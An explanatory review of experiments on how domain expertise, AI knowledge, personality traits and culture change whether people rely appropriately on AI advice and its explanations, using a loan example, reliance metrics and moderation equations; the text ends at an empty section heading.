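# How expertise, personality and culture change people's use of AI explanations, and what studies of lay participants can show

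## What AI explanations are and how their use is measured

An AI explanation is information that comes with an AI output and shows why the system produced it. For example, a bank's software may recommend refusing a loan and list the factors that most affected the recommendation. Hospital software may mark the part of a scan that caused it to flag a possible tumour. Many current models are too complex for their users to interpret directly, so a separate method often has to produce the explanation. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, notes that the European Union's data protection regulation obliges operators to give people affected by automated systems "meaningful information about the logic involved".

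AI explanations are usually meant to help people decide when to follow the system and when to overrule it. Researchers test this with experiments and normally report the average result across all participants. An average rise of five points can mean that everyone's score rose a little, or that novices' scores rose a lot and specialists' scores not at all. To tell these cases apart, researchers need exact terms for what participants saw, what they did and who they were.

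### Explaining one loan decision

*Explanation Navigator* (2026) showed participants a credit applicant called Emily. The AI system had predicted a score of 36 for her and declined her application, and a chart showed how each factor had moved the score. This kind of explanation is called a feature attribution, and it gives the amount by which each input pushed the output up or down. SHAP, a common method, uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint payoff among the players. Here the inputs are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. If the average were 52, Emily's missed payments might contribute −12, her short credit history −7 and her income +3 (the average, these factors and their amounts are invented). The contributions add up to −16, which accounts for the difference between 52 and her score of 36.

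A system can also show the user cases similar to Emily's. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, ran a loan experiment in which one group saw the three past applications closest to the one under review, with the differing entries highlighted. The three closest to Emily's might all have short credit histories and be labelled as refusals. The user has to infer the reason for the system's prediction from these similarities. The label on each past application was also the system's own prediction, so three matching labels show that the system is consistent, but not that it is right.

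A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the result. For example, Emily would have got credit if she had missed two fewer payments. Ma observes that declined applicants tend to want to know this. Cau and Spano showed three counterfactuals at a time, generated by software designed to make them differ from one another. They also tested if-then rules, such as "if there are more than two missed payments and less than three years of history, decline", and showed beside each rule how reliably it predicts the system's output.

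Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also write rationales for predictions. For Emily, a model might write a paragraph explaining that her missed payments outweigh her income. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o read a person's record, predict an outcome and explain the prediction, in a neutral style or in more persuasive ones. The model writes the reasons along with the prediction, and they aren't based on a separate analysis of the model. A prompt can therefore make the reasons more persuasive without making the prediction better. Other tools use a language model only to put the results of a method like SHAP into prose. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, built a loan assistant that works this way. It matches the user's question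 to one of five explanation methods and writes up what the method returns.

### The standard experiment

The basic design comes from psychologists' studies of advice between people, in which a "judge" has to make a decision and may accept or reject the advice of an "advisor". *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how AI researchers adopted this framework, with the AI as the advisor. Participants work through a series of cases whose correct answers the researchers know. Before deciding, they see the AI's recommendation, which is randomly shown with or without an explanation.

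Cau and Spano recruited 288 people online. Each made eight practice loan decisions with feedback and then eight test decisions without it, for a small bonus per correct answer. The interface listed the AI's accuracy as about 83%, but the researchers chose the test loans so that the AI was wrong on three of the eight. Researchers need enough wrong advice to study how people handle it, so participants often see a less accurate AI than the one described to them.

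Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. Reliance is following the AI's advice, over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. These are all measures of behaviour, and how well an experiment captures them depends on when the advice appears.

In a one-step experiment the case and the advice appear together. Reliance then means simple agreement, and it includes every case where the person would have reached the same answer alone. In a two-step experiment people decide first, see the advice and may then change their minds. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found the two-step design in 20 of them. It allows researchers to sort decisions as follows, a scheme that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out:

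| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |

Two ratios follow from the table. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first decision and right advice in which the person switched to the advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first decision and wrong advice in which the person kept their decision. Both ratios exclude cases where the first decision already matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on it. The one-step design is also realistic, since many working systems show the case and the recommendation on screen together.

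A reliance rate alone is a poor measure of decision quality. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows this arithmetically. If an AI is right in two-thirds of cases and people follow it in two-thirds of cases, their accuracy can range from 33.3%, if they overrule only correct recommendations, to 100%, if they overrule only wrong ones.

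Real participants fall somewhere in between. In Cau and Spano's experiment, 85% of participants followed one wrong recommendation shown with high confidence, while 44% followed a correct one shown with low confidence.

### Why trust and reliance diverge

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes trust as a willingness or intention to rely on a system. More trust might lead people to follow more advice, but other things also affect their behaviour. The same paper notes that people can over-rely on a system by mistake, or because they want to avoid responsibility for the decision. Raees and Papangelis add that people may have to use a system even when they have little trust in it.

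Convenience can lead people to rely more on a source they rate lower. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews with students who rated human experts above AI as sources of knowledge but relied more on AI. The proposed explanation is that approaching an expert involves social difficulties that typing a question does not.

The kind of trust a questionnaire measures also matters. Propensity to trust is a person's general readiness to trust, before any experience with the system. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) distinguishes it from the trust participants report after each problem they solve with the AI, and predicts that higher reported trust after one problem will go with accepting the next recommendation. A single questionnaire at the end of a session can't track how trust changes from one problem to the next.

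### The need for an arm with advice but no explanation

If people who receive advice with an explanation decide better than people who receive neither, the advice alone might account for the improvement. To measure the explanation's effect, a study also needs a group, or "arm", that receives the same advice without the explanation.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) shows how comparing only unaided answers with answers given after explained advice can mislead. Participants answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% to 48.8%. Comparing only the first and last stages would show a gain of 11.8 points from explained advice, but the middle figure shows that the explanation added nothing to accuracy. Participants' confidence still rose over the stages. However, everybody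 saw the explanation last, after answering twice, when few may still have been open to changing their answers.

Randomly assigning participants to separate groups avoids that problem. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared groups given no AI, an AI prediction alone, or a prediction with an explanation. The prediction made people's decisions more accurate, but adding an explanation made no significant difference to accuracy.

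Newer forms of explanation have not clearly produced different results. Marusich and colleagues gave 320 participants either a prediction alone or a prediction with a written rationale. Neutral rationales significantly raised reliance but did not change accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. A study of 306 people by He and colleagues found something similar. Participants who got loan advice alone agreed with it 74% of the time, compared with 85 to 89% in the groups that also got explanations. When a participant's first decision was right and the advice was wrong, the advice-only group kept that decision 57% of the time and the other groups 11 to 29%. Neither accuracy nor scores on the general trust scale differed significantly, so in this study reliance changed without a matching change in reported trust. However,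 average times were 34 to 62 minutes with explanations and 22 without, and the extra time spent with the system may account for part of the effect.

Explanations can also show no average effect because two opposite effects cancel out. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an experiment that used questions from the American law school admission test. Explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, with no observable gain overall.

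By contrast, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations to the same advice raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, without measurably reducing people's readiness to override errors. The gain is small, and the lower end of its confidence interval is zero.

Even when a study includes the right groups, its findings depend on which one serves as the baseline. Cau and Spano had an advice-only group but used the group without any AI as their baseline. Counterfactuals came closest to improving accuracy but missed the study's threshold for significance. The groups that received AI advice did not differ from one another, so this result is not evidence that the explanation itself helped. The advice-only group also saw the system's confidence and overall accuracy, both of which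 Ma counts as explanations. Groups labelled "without explanation" may therefore see different information in different studies.

### Kinds of difference between people

Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject the decision is about, such as radiology or lending. AI expertise is knowledge of how AI systems work. An engineer may understand how SHAP produced Emily's chart but not know whether two missed payments should be enough to reject an application. Many loan officers will be able to judge the missed payments without knowing how SHAP works. A lay participant has no professional knowledge of the subject, but may know a little or a lot about AI.

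Experiments often measure only domain expertise or only AI expertise, or measure each with about one question. Cau and Spano asked about experience with loan approval, and the average answer was 1.83 on a scale from 1 to 5. He and colleagues asked about machine learning, and 22.5% of their participants had some background in it. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) uses separate ratings from 0 to 10 for theoretical knowledge of AI and practical experience with it. All of these measures are self-reported.

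Personality covers lasting dispositions such as propensity to trust, need for cognition (how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking) and risk aversion (preferring a safer option to a riskier one of equal or higher expected value). These dispositions are distinct from knowledge, so two radiologists with the same training can differ on all of them. Culture means the habits and expectations that members of a society share, including what they think a good explanation looks like.

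### Moderators

A moderator is a characteristic that changes the size or direction of an explanation's effect. Researchers usually test for one with an equation of this form:

Y = b0 + b1E + b2C + b3(E × C)

Y is the outcome, for instance the percentage of wrong recommendations that people follow. E is 1 if they saw an explanation and 0 if they saw the advice alone. C is the characteristic, here 1 for experts and 0 for lay participants. Some invented figures show what each term does:

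| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay participants | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Experts | 30% | 30% | 0 points |

The lay rate without an explanation, b0, is 50. The explanation's effect on lay participants, b1, is +10. Without an explanation, the expert rate is 20 points lower than the lay rate, so b2 is −20. For experts with an explanation, these three terms add up to 50 + 10 − 20 = 40, but the observed rate is 30, so b3 is −10. This last term is the moderation, the difference between the explanation's effect on experts (0) and its effect on lay participants (+10).

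It is easy to mistake b2 for b3. A study may report that experts follow bad advice less often than novices, and this can be true and useful even if the explanation affects both groups equally. A study shows moderation only if the explanation changes the two groups' behavior by different amounts, and detecting that difference usually takes far more participants than detecting b1.

Whether a study finds moderation also depends on the scale it uses. Many papers report odds (the chance of something happening divided by the chance of its not happening) instead of percentage points. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 10% to about 14% both multiply the odds by 1.5, so a researcher comparing them would find no moderation in odds but a fair amount in percentage points.

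In an experiment with only lay participants, C is 0 for everyone, so the data give b0 and b1 but no information about b3. Many experiments have this limitation because they use a convenience sample, meaning participants chosen because they are easy to recruit, such as students or online panel workers. Marusich and colleagues and Cau and Spano both recruited theirs on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes both countries and the samples drawn from them. The target population is the people the researchers want their conclusion to apply to, which for a bank's lending tool would be the loan officers who use it. With the invented figures above, a bank that relied on a lay sample would expect 10 points more over-reliance from its loan officers, when the true figure would be zero.

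## Why a person's background might change what an explanation does

An explanation can change someone's decision only if they read it and can use what they learn. A loan officer, a student and a software engineer will differ in how much effort it takes them to read and use Emily's chart, and in how much they could gain from it. Theories about effort, personality and culture predict who will use explanations well, though some of these predictions conflict.

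### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea in behavioural economics that people make the effort to think when they expect enough in return. Someone who receives advice from an AI can accept it, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the task by solving it alone or verifying the advice. An explanation should reduce over-reliance if it makes verifying the advice much easier. On this view, over-reliance is a choice, even if people often make it without noticing.

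The account is verbal, but a simple inequality captures most of it. A person checks the advice when

q × d × V > k

Here q is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong, and d is the chance that checking would reveal the error and lead to the right answer. V is the value of being right, and k is the effort checking takes. Suppose a person thinks the AI has a 20% chance of being wrong, and checking would catch half the errors. If a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth 5 cents. If it earns one cent, checking is worth a tenth of a cent, and hardly anyone would bother.

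Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 American online workers, who had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighting made no notable difference to over-reliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest, a 50 by 50 grid. When the same path appeared as a list of words ("left, up, right"), participants over-relied about as much as with the suggestion alone. Raising the bonus for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. In a small exploratory study, the part of the path beyond the wall turned blue, and none of the 15 participants who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion.

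The last study measured how much reward participants would give up for an explanation by having them choose repeatedly between a larger reward without it and a smaller reward with it. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for highlighting on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions.

These results support the account, but mazes suit it unusually well. A highlighted path contains everything needed to check the answer, and any adult can see whether it crosses a wall. Emily's chart, by contrast, shows that missed payments took 12 points off her score, and the reader needs to know something about lending to judge whether that is reasonable. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately chose a task that needs no specialist knowledge and left the effect of expertise to future research.

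### Why experts could gain more or less

Domain expertise makes checking an AI's recommendation quicker and more likely to succeed, but experts don't necessarily gain more from explanations than novices do. An experienced loan officer can check the recommendation against Emily's file without an explanation, so the explanation's effect is the difference between how well the officer decides with it and without it.

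Suppose that three people will each spend up to five minutes checking a recommendation. The times below are invented.

| | Ordinary loan, advice alone | Ordinary loan, with explanation | Complicated loan, advice alone | Complicated loan, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay participant | 20 min | 15 min | 60 min | 45 min |
| Trainee | 10 min | 4 min | 30 min | 12 min |
| Experienced officer | 3 min | 1 min | 9 min | 3 min |

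On the ordinary loan, the explanation changes only the trainee's behaviour, because the officer checks with or without it and the lay participant never checks. On the complicated loan, where everything takes three times as long, the explanation changes only the officer's behaviour. Researchers who compared trainees with officers on ordinary loans would therefore conclude that less knowledgeable people benefit more, but if they used complicated loans they would conclude the opposite. The cost-benefit account is compatible with both results. To predict which one will occur, researchers would have to measure how long each group takes to check each kind of case.

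Experts also have less to gain from the advice itself, because they make fewer mistakes for it to correct. Take yes-or-no decisions in which the AI is right 80% of the time, lay participants 60% and experts 90%, and assume that people's errors are unrelated to the AI's. Out of 100 cases:

| | Person wrong, AI right | Person right, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lay participants | 32 | 12 |
| Experts | 8 | 18 |

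Now suppose that an explanation makes everyone switch to the AI's answer in an extra 10% of these disagreements. Lay participants correct 3.2 more errors and introduce 1.2, a net gain of 2 right answers. Experts correct 0.8 more and introduce 1.8, a net loss of 1. An explanation that only makes advice more persuasive could therefore look helpful in a lay sample but worsen experts' decisions in a bank.

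Working conditions also affect how people use explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who had no time to work through feature-based explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. They had the knowledge to check the explanations, but time pressure made checking harder.

An engineer who knows SHAP can read Emily's chart quickly and knows that it describes the model's arithmetic, so she should be less likely to take it as proof that the score is right. But knowing the method could also make her too comfortable with the system, so the direction of AI expertise's effect is uncertain too.

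### Trust, risk and the enjoyment of thinking

Vasconcelos and colleagues withheld the AI's accuracy and called its answers "suggestions", partly to keep differences in trust from affecting the results. The inequality can still represent a greater propensity to trust as a lower q. People who expect machines to work well see less point in checking, so they should accept more of both good and bad advice, with more over-reliance and less under-reliance.

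The effect of adding an explanation is harder to predict. Trusting people might take the presence of reasons as a sign of quality. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations with no real information raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as genuine ones. But people who already follow almost all advice can't follow much more of it, so explanations might change sceptics' behaviour more, by reassuring them. Propensity to trust should also matter less as people see the system succeed and fail. Experiments that give no feedback during the test may therefore overstate its influence in workplaces where mistakes eventually come to light.

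Risk aversion can make people rely on an AI more or less. It shouldn't matter for a single decision that is either right or wrong, with a fixed reward for being right, because even a very cautious person wants the answer that is more likely to be right. It matters when someone is unsure how accurate a source will be over many decisions. A loan officer might know from long experience that she gets about seven loans in ten right, and think a new AI system equally likely to get five or nine right. Both have an expected score of seven, but the AI's score is less certain. If she is risk-averse, she will keep to her own judgement, and she will under-rely on the AI whenever it is right and she is wrong.

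A novice at the same bank may be in the opposite position. The system he uses has a long record of getting seven in ten loans right, but he has never judged one and might get five or nine in ten right himself. The AI is the safe choice for him, so risk aversion leads him to accept its errors along with its good advice. An explanation could also affect the two of them differently. If it reassures the officer that the AI's reasons are sound, the AI will seem less risky to her and she should rely on it more. If it shows the novice a reason he finds odd, he could start to see the AI as risky and rely on it less.

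Consequences at work can also change which choice seems risky. If a bank makes its staff justify every decision to overrule the software, overruling becomes the risky choice even for an officer who trusts her own judgement. And if a bad loan costs far more than a lost customer, a risk-averse officer may follow the AI when it recommends refusal and ignore it when it recommends approval. Her overall reliance rate would then look ordinary. A study that correlates risk aversion with reliance is hard to interpret unless the researchers also ask participants which option seemed riskier. The maze studies can't show how the risk of a loss affects reliance, because participants could win a bonus but never lose money.

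Need for cognition should work mainly through k, since people who enjoy effort mind it less. These people should over-rely less whether or not they get an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected explanations to make little difference to them, because they would check the advice anyway. One could just as reasonably expect a larger difference, because only people who like thinking will read the explanation properly. On the hardest mazes, need for cognition did not notably change the explanation's effect. In an exploratory analysis of the medium mazes, the effect was smaller among people who scored higher, as Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected. They suggest that the hardest mazes may have been so demanding that even people who enjoy effort gave up and relied on the AI. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

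### How people in different cultures explain behaviour

Culture could matter at an earlier stage, by affecting what a person accepts as a good reason. In psychology, an attribution is a person's explanation of why someone behaved as they did. A dispositional attribution refers to something inside the person who acted, such as personality or attitude, and a situational one refers to circumstances, such as a social role or a lack of money.

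Miller (1984) compared how people in the United States and Hindus in India explained another person's behaviour. Macmillan's textbook figure *Cultural difference in making attributions* gives the measure as dispositional attributions divided by the total of dispositional and situational ones. This proportion was higher among Americans, and the gap was wider among adults than among children, which suggests that people acquire the habit as they grow up.

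Morris and Peng (1994), in *Culture and Cause*, tested how American and Chinese students perceived the causes of events, compared newspaper reports of the same crimes, and surveyed people about the importance of personal and situational causes. In the best-known part, described by Talhelm and colleagues (2025) in *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*, students watched a cartoon blue fish join a group, swim away from it or have the group catch up with it. They then rated how far internal and external factors influenced the fish, and Chinese students gave more weight to external factors than American students did. Similarly, English-language newspapers explained crimes more by the person's disposition, and Chinese-language newspapers more by the situation. Chinese respondents were also more likely to attribute a murder to stress or social pressure, and Americans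 to personality or mental illness. But the two groups of students did not differ when they were shown physical events rather than social ones.

Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan (1999) reviewed the evidence and concluded that explaining behaviour by a person's character is widespread across cultures, including in East Asia. They attributed the cultural difference mainly to a stronger belief in East Asia that context matters, together with a view of character as easier to change. East Asians are therefore more likely to avoid the correspondence bias, the tendency to infer a trait from behaviour that circumstances would explain, but only when the circumstances are easy to see.

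The attribution difference has replicated better than many cultural differences in psychology. Carstensen, Cao and colleagues (2024) report in *Cognitive diversity in context* that only 5 of 12 tasks in earlier work with American and Chinese adults showed robust differences in the predicted direction, and that attribution was among the findings that replicated. In their own study, they told children aged 3 to 12 about two children who jumped into a pool but would not play on a bicycle, and asked why each avoided the bicycle. Chinese children gave more situational answers, such as that the bicycle was dangerous, than US children did (0.82 against 0.58 on average). The researchers recruited largely through universities and parents' referrals, so neither group represents its country.

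Researchers disagree about what causes the difference. According to *Probing the Cultural Constitution of Causal Cognition*, some attribute it to implicit theories that direct attention to internal or external causes, and others to the language and content of the material. Some experiments suggest that rewording the description of an event alone can shift attention from whoever caused it to the object affected. If language causes the difference, translating an AI explanation might change its effect even on the same reader.

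The tendency also varies within a person. Talhelm and colleagues showed Chinese college students images associated with either Chinese or American culture before asking them for attributions. Chinese images increased external attributions, and American images increased internal ones. Nationality therefore only partly predicts how a person will explain something on a given occasion.

### Do AI explanations suit some cultures better?

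Peters and Carman (2024) apply this psychology to AI in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*. They call an explanation internalist if it refers to an agent's inner states, and externalist if it refers to roles, rules or circumstances. For example, an internalist explanation of why a nurse helps a patient might be that she wants to, while an externalist one might be that looking after patients is her job.

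Peters and Carman argue that most AI explanations are internalist, because they describe the factors inside a model that determined its output. Many also use mental language and tell users what the system "thinks" or "knows". Some AI researchers defend this style because people generally explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. Peters and Carman reply that the attribution studies show that this habit is stronger in individualist cultures, where people tend to see the self as separate from others, than in collectivist ones, where they tend to see it as connected to others. Users in collectivist cultures may therefore find internalist explanations less satisfactory and less trustworthy. The argument is about lay users, and they accept that specialists who debug a system need to see its internals.

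They illustrate the contrast by rewriting explanations from published studies. In one study, a learning tool called Wiski explains a recommended exercise with the message, "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise!" Their externalist version is, "In most Wiski users with your current level, this level matched that exercise!"

As far as Peters and Carman knew, nobody had tested whether people from different cultures respond differently to such pairs. A test would need more careful wording, because the new sentence removes the word "thinks" but also adds evidence about other users. If Chinese students preferred it, they might be responding to that evidence, and American students might prefer it for the same reason.

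A larger difficulty is that the psychological research concerns the behaviour of people, or of cartoon fish that act like people. It may not carry over to AI, depending on whether users see a system as an agent or as a mechanism. Morris and Peng's result for physical events is relevant because someone who thinks of a credit model as a calculator has no obvious reason to explain its behaviour as they would a colleague's. If so, culture should matter most for chatbots and other systems that talk about themselves, and much less for a bar chart.

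It is also unclear what counts as internal in Emily's case. Peters and Carman class feature attributions as internalist because they describe the model's own decision factors. But "two missed payments" is a fact about Emily's record, which a reader may see as evidence of carelessness or of a difficult year. Someone who looks for situational causes might not object to learning how the model works but still want to know why Emily missed the payments. Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan's conclusion also suggests adding context to the explanation rather than removing the model's reasons.

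Peters and Carman, and Carstensen and colleagues, both cite Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier (2002) on the weaknesses of dividing cultures into individualist and collectivist. People within one country vary so much that national borders don't separate cultures cleanly, and measures of individual people's collectivism have often been unreliable. Carstensen and colleagues also cite Na and colleagues (2010), who used ten measures of social orientation and ten of thinking style and found little evidence that the differences between groups come from consistent differences between individuals.

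This makes culture hard to test as a moderator. Researchers who use each participant's collectivism score may find no effect even if two countries differ. If they compare countries instead, they may find a difference but be unable to show that collectivism caused it, since countries also differ in language, schooling and experience with AI. Peters and Carman acknowledge that their categories risk stereotyping users. They recommend recording nationality, ethnic background, country of residence, home language and the relevant cultural attitudes separately, then checking which best predicts people's responses.

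The cultural prediction is about satisfaction and trust, so even if it is right, the effect on reliance remains uncertain. A user who finds an explanation unsatisfying might ignore it and follow the advice anyway, which would leave reliance about the same as with advice alone. Or the poor explanation might make the user less willing to follow the advice, which would increase under-reliance.

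## Experiments that compare people with different knowledge of the subject or of AI

Specialists are expensive and hard to recruit, so some researchers study the effect of knowledge by using the same kind of participant throughout and comparing a familiar task with an unfamiliar one.

### Changing the task or changing the person

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, asked online workers to make predictions with an AI's help. One task was to predict whether a criminal defendant would reoffend, which most people feel they know something about. The other was to predict what kind of trees covered a piece of land, from measurements such as elevation. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction. Others also saw one of four explanations: the factors that most influenced the model's predictions overall, a feature attribution for the case at hand, similar past cases or a counterfactual.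 Wang and Yin looked for three benefits: a better understanding of the model, awareness of when its predictions were uncertain, and trust that was higher when the model was right than when it was wrong.

On the forest task, many of the explanations had none of these benefits. On the reoffending task, feature attributions had more of them than the other kinds of explanation, while counterfactuals did not seem to help people trust the model at the right times. Wang and Yin added a more complex model in a 2022 follow-up, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, and feature attributions still did best on the familiar task.

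Wang and Yin compared two tasks rather than people with different knowledge, so their study doesn't show that explanations need a knowledgeable reader. The tasks also differ in more than familiarity. People can easily guess which way a long criminal record should push a prediction, but few could guess how elevation affects tree cover. People also have moral views about crime that they don't have about forests, and one task may be harder than the other. Any of these differences could change how an explanation affects people. Feeling familiar with crime is also very different from having a probation officer's knowledge of it.

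A study could separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of the task by having foresters and probation officers do both the tree task and the reoffending task. If knowledge makes the difference, explanations should help the foresters more with trees and the probation officers more with reoffending. If explanations help both groups more with reoffending, the cause is probably something about the task.

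Researchers can also supply participants with knowledge of the subject. In *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI and task performance*, Dikmen and Burns (2022) had non-experts invest in a simulated peer-to-peer lending market, in which individuals lend to one another through a website. An AI assistant advised them, and the researchers controlled whether they also had access to domain knowledge that expert decision makers had identified. Participants with access relied less on the assistant when it was wrong and reported less trust in it, but their investments did no better overall.

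Because Dikmen and Burns controlled who had the knowledge, they could rule out pre-existing scepticism among people who become lenders as an explanation. However, they supplied only a small part of what a loan officer learns from years of seeing which borrowers repay. They also varied the knowledge but not the explanation, so they could estimate b2 in the earlier equation, the difference that knowledge makes, but not b3, the moderation.

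### Subject experts and the system's mistakes

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, analysed data from 111 people, about half of whom had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology. The others, most of them computing students, knew little or nothing about insects. Everyone reviewed the same 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a species label and a highlighted region that supposedly showed what the label was based on. An entomologist had written the labels and drawn the highlights without a real classifier, and 21 of the 40 labels were wrong. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. They rated their trust after every five images.

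The order of the labels made no significant difference to the novices, who greatly overestimated the system's accuracy either way. Experts who saw the correct labels first began with fairly high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared. Experts who saw the errors first started with low trust and hardly raised it, even though the last 19 labels were all correct. Of these 27 experts, 11 wrote that they did not trust the system at all, and only 8 described any increase in trust.

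On average over the session, the experts who saw errors first trusted the system significantly less than every other group. Nourani and colleagues report no such gap between novices and the experts who saw correct labels first. A comparison of experts and novices could therefore have found a large or small difference in trust, depending on which images came first.

This is probably because the experts could see the mistakes. Nourani and colleagues suggest that novices would behave the same way on a task where they could recognise errors. A later experiment, reported in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), supports this. Participants used an AI tool to check whether people in cooking videos were following kitchen rules, which takes no special training. Those who saw the system's strengths first relied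 on it too much and made more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves and made fewer errors, but underestimated what the system could do.

The insect study can't show whether the highlights helped anyone, because every participant saw them. The two groups probably differed in their knowledge of AI as well as of insects, since most of the novices studied computing. If computing students are more comfortable with a classifier, that may explain some of the novices' extra trust.

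An explanation can be wrong even when the advice is right. An AI might name a bird correctly but point to a wing marking that the species doesn't have. An experienced birdwatcher could notice the mistake and either keep the correct name or reject it along with the bad reason. A beginner would probably accept both the name and the reason. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) tested explanations like this in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, with 136 participants of differing expertise in identifying birds. They found that incorrect explanations and people's expertise both influenced reliance and the joint performance of person and AI.

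Incorrect explanations can also do harm that does not show up in measures of reliance. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) found in *Don't be fooled* that wrong explanations attached to correct advice left people with faulty reasoning after they stopped working with the AI. In the bird example, the beginner would get the answer right and be scored as relying correctly, but would look for the wrong marking next time.

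### Readers with and without a background in AI

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, found that knowledge of AI can make people more likely to read too much into an explanation. They compared 96 American students on a university AI course with 83 American workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Everyone took a knowledge test and rated their own knowledge. The students had to score at least 4 out of 5 on the test, and the workers had to report no knowledge of programming or AI. The groups did not differ significantly in age or education.

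Participants imagined they were stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots fetching supplies across a field of boulders and a river of lava. The robots made identical moves, with the same successes and failures, but described their actions differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language. Another only announced its moves, as in "I will move right". The third displayed unlabelled numbers called Q-values, which are the program's estimates of how much future reward each possible move would bring. They show which move the program rates highest, but not why.

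Participants ranked the robots on five measures: understandability, intelligence, friendliness, how confident they were in the robot, and whether they would give it a second chance. The students ranked the robot that gave reasons first on all five. They found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but considered it more intelligent. In their comments, many took the numbers as a sign of an algorithm at work and thought they could use them to fix the robot if it failed. Although the students had recently taken exams on this type of AI, very few recognised what the numbers were.

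On every quality except intelligence, the workers without an AI background ranked the robot that announced its moves above the one that gave numbers. They had no clear preference on intelligence. They liked being able to check that the robot did what it had announced. Some also thought the numbers were a sign of intelligence, but for a different reason. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent".

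Ehsan and colleagues conclude that the students had more misplaced faith in numbers. The rankings support this for confidence, understandability and willingness to give a second chance, where the students ranked the robot with numbers significantly higher than the workers did. They don't clearly support it for intelligence, because the groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked that robot (p = 0.178). The students showed a significant preference for numbers over announcements and the workers did not, but that alone does not show that the two groups differ.

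Participants in this study did not have to decide whether to follow a robot, so it shows how people interpret explanations, not how far they rely on them. The third-year students had learned that numbers inside a program can be useful, but may have had little experience of numbers that turn out to be useless. A practising engineer who has spent years debugging such systems might be more sceptical.

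More recent evidence suggests that experience with AI in general and experience with explanations can have opposite effects. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people from Prolific seven charts explaining an AI system's predictions, including SHAP plots. Participants saw each chart once on its own and once with a written explanation of it by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised their reported understanding by 0.35 points and their reported trust by 0.26 on five-point scales. Because the chart was always present, these figures measure the effect of adding a second explanation to a first.

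The text raised trust more among people who used AI more often, but it raised trust and understanding less among people who often used explanation tools. People who use a chatbot every day may be inclined to believe what a chatbot writes, while people used to reading SHAP plots may need a text less. Frequent users of explanation tools also gave higher ratings overall, so their ratings had less room to rise on a five-point scale.

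These results came from exploratory analyses with weak measures of experience. About 95% of participants used AI at least weekly, so the analysis mostly compares frequent users with very frequent ones. Some 59% also said they used explanation tools at least weekly, which is surprisingly high for a general online sample, and some of them may have counted any chatbot that explains things. The main model also overstates the statistical evidence for the effect of explanation tools, because it did not allow the text's effect to vary from person to person. Truss and colleagues also report a simpler calculation with one change score per participant, where the correlation between tool use and gains in understanding is modest (r = −0.23, p = 0.010).

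### Knowing how to solve the problem

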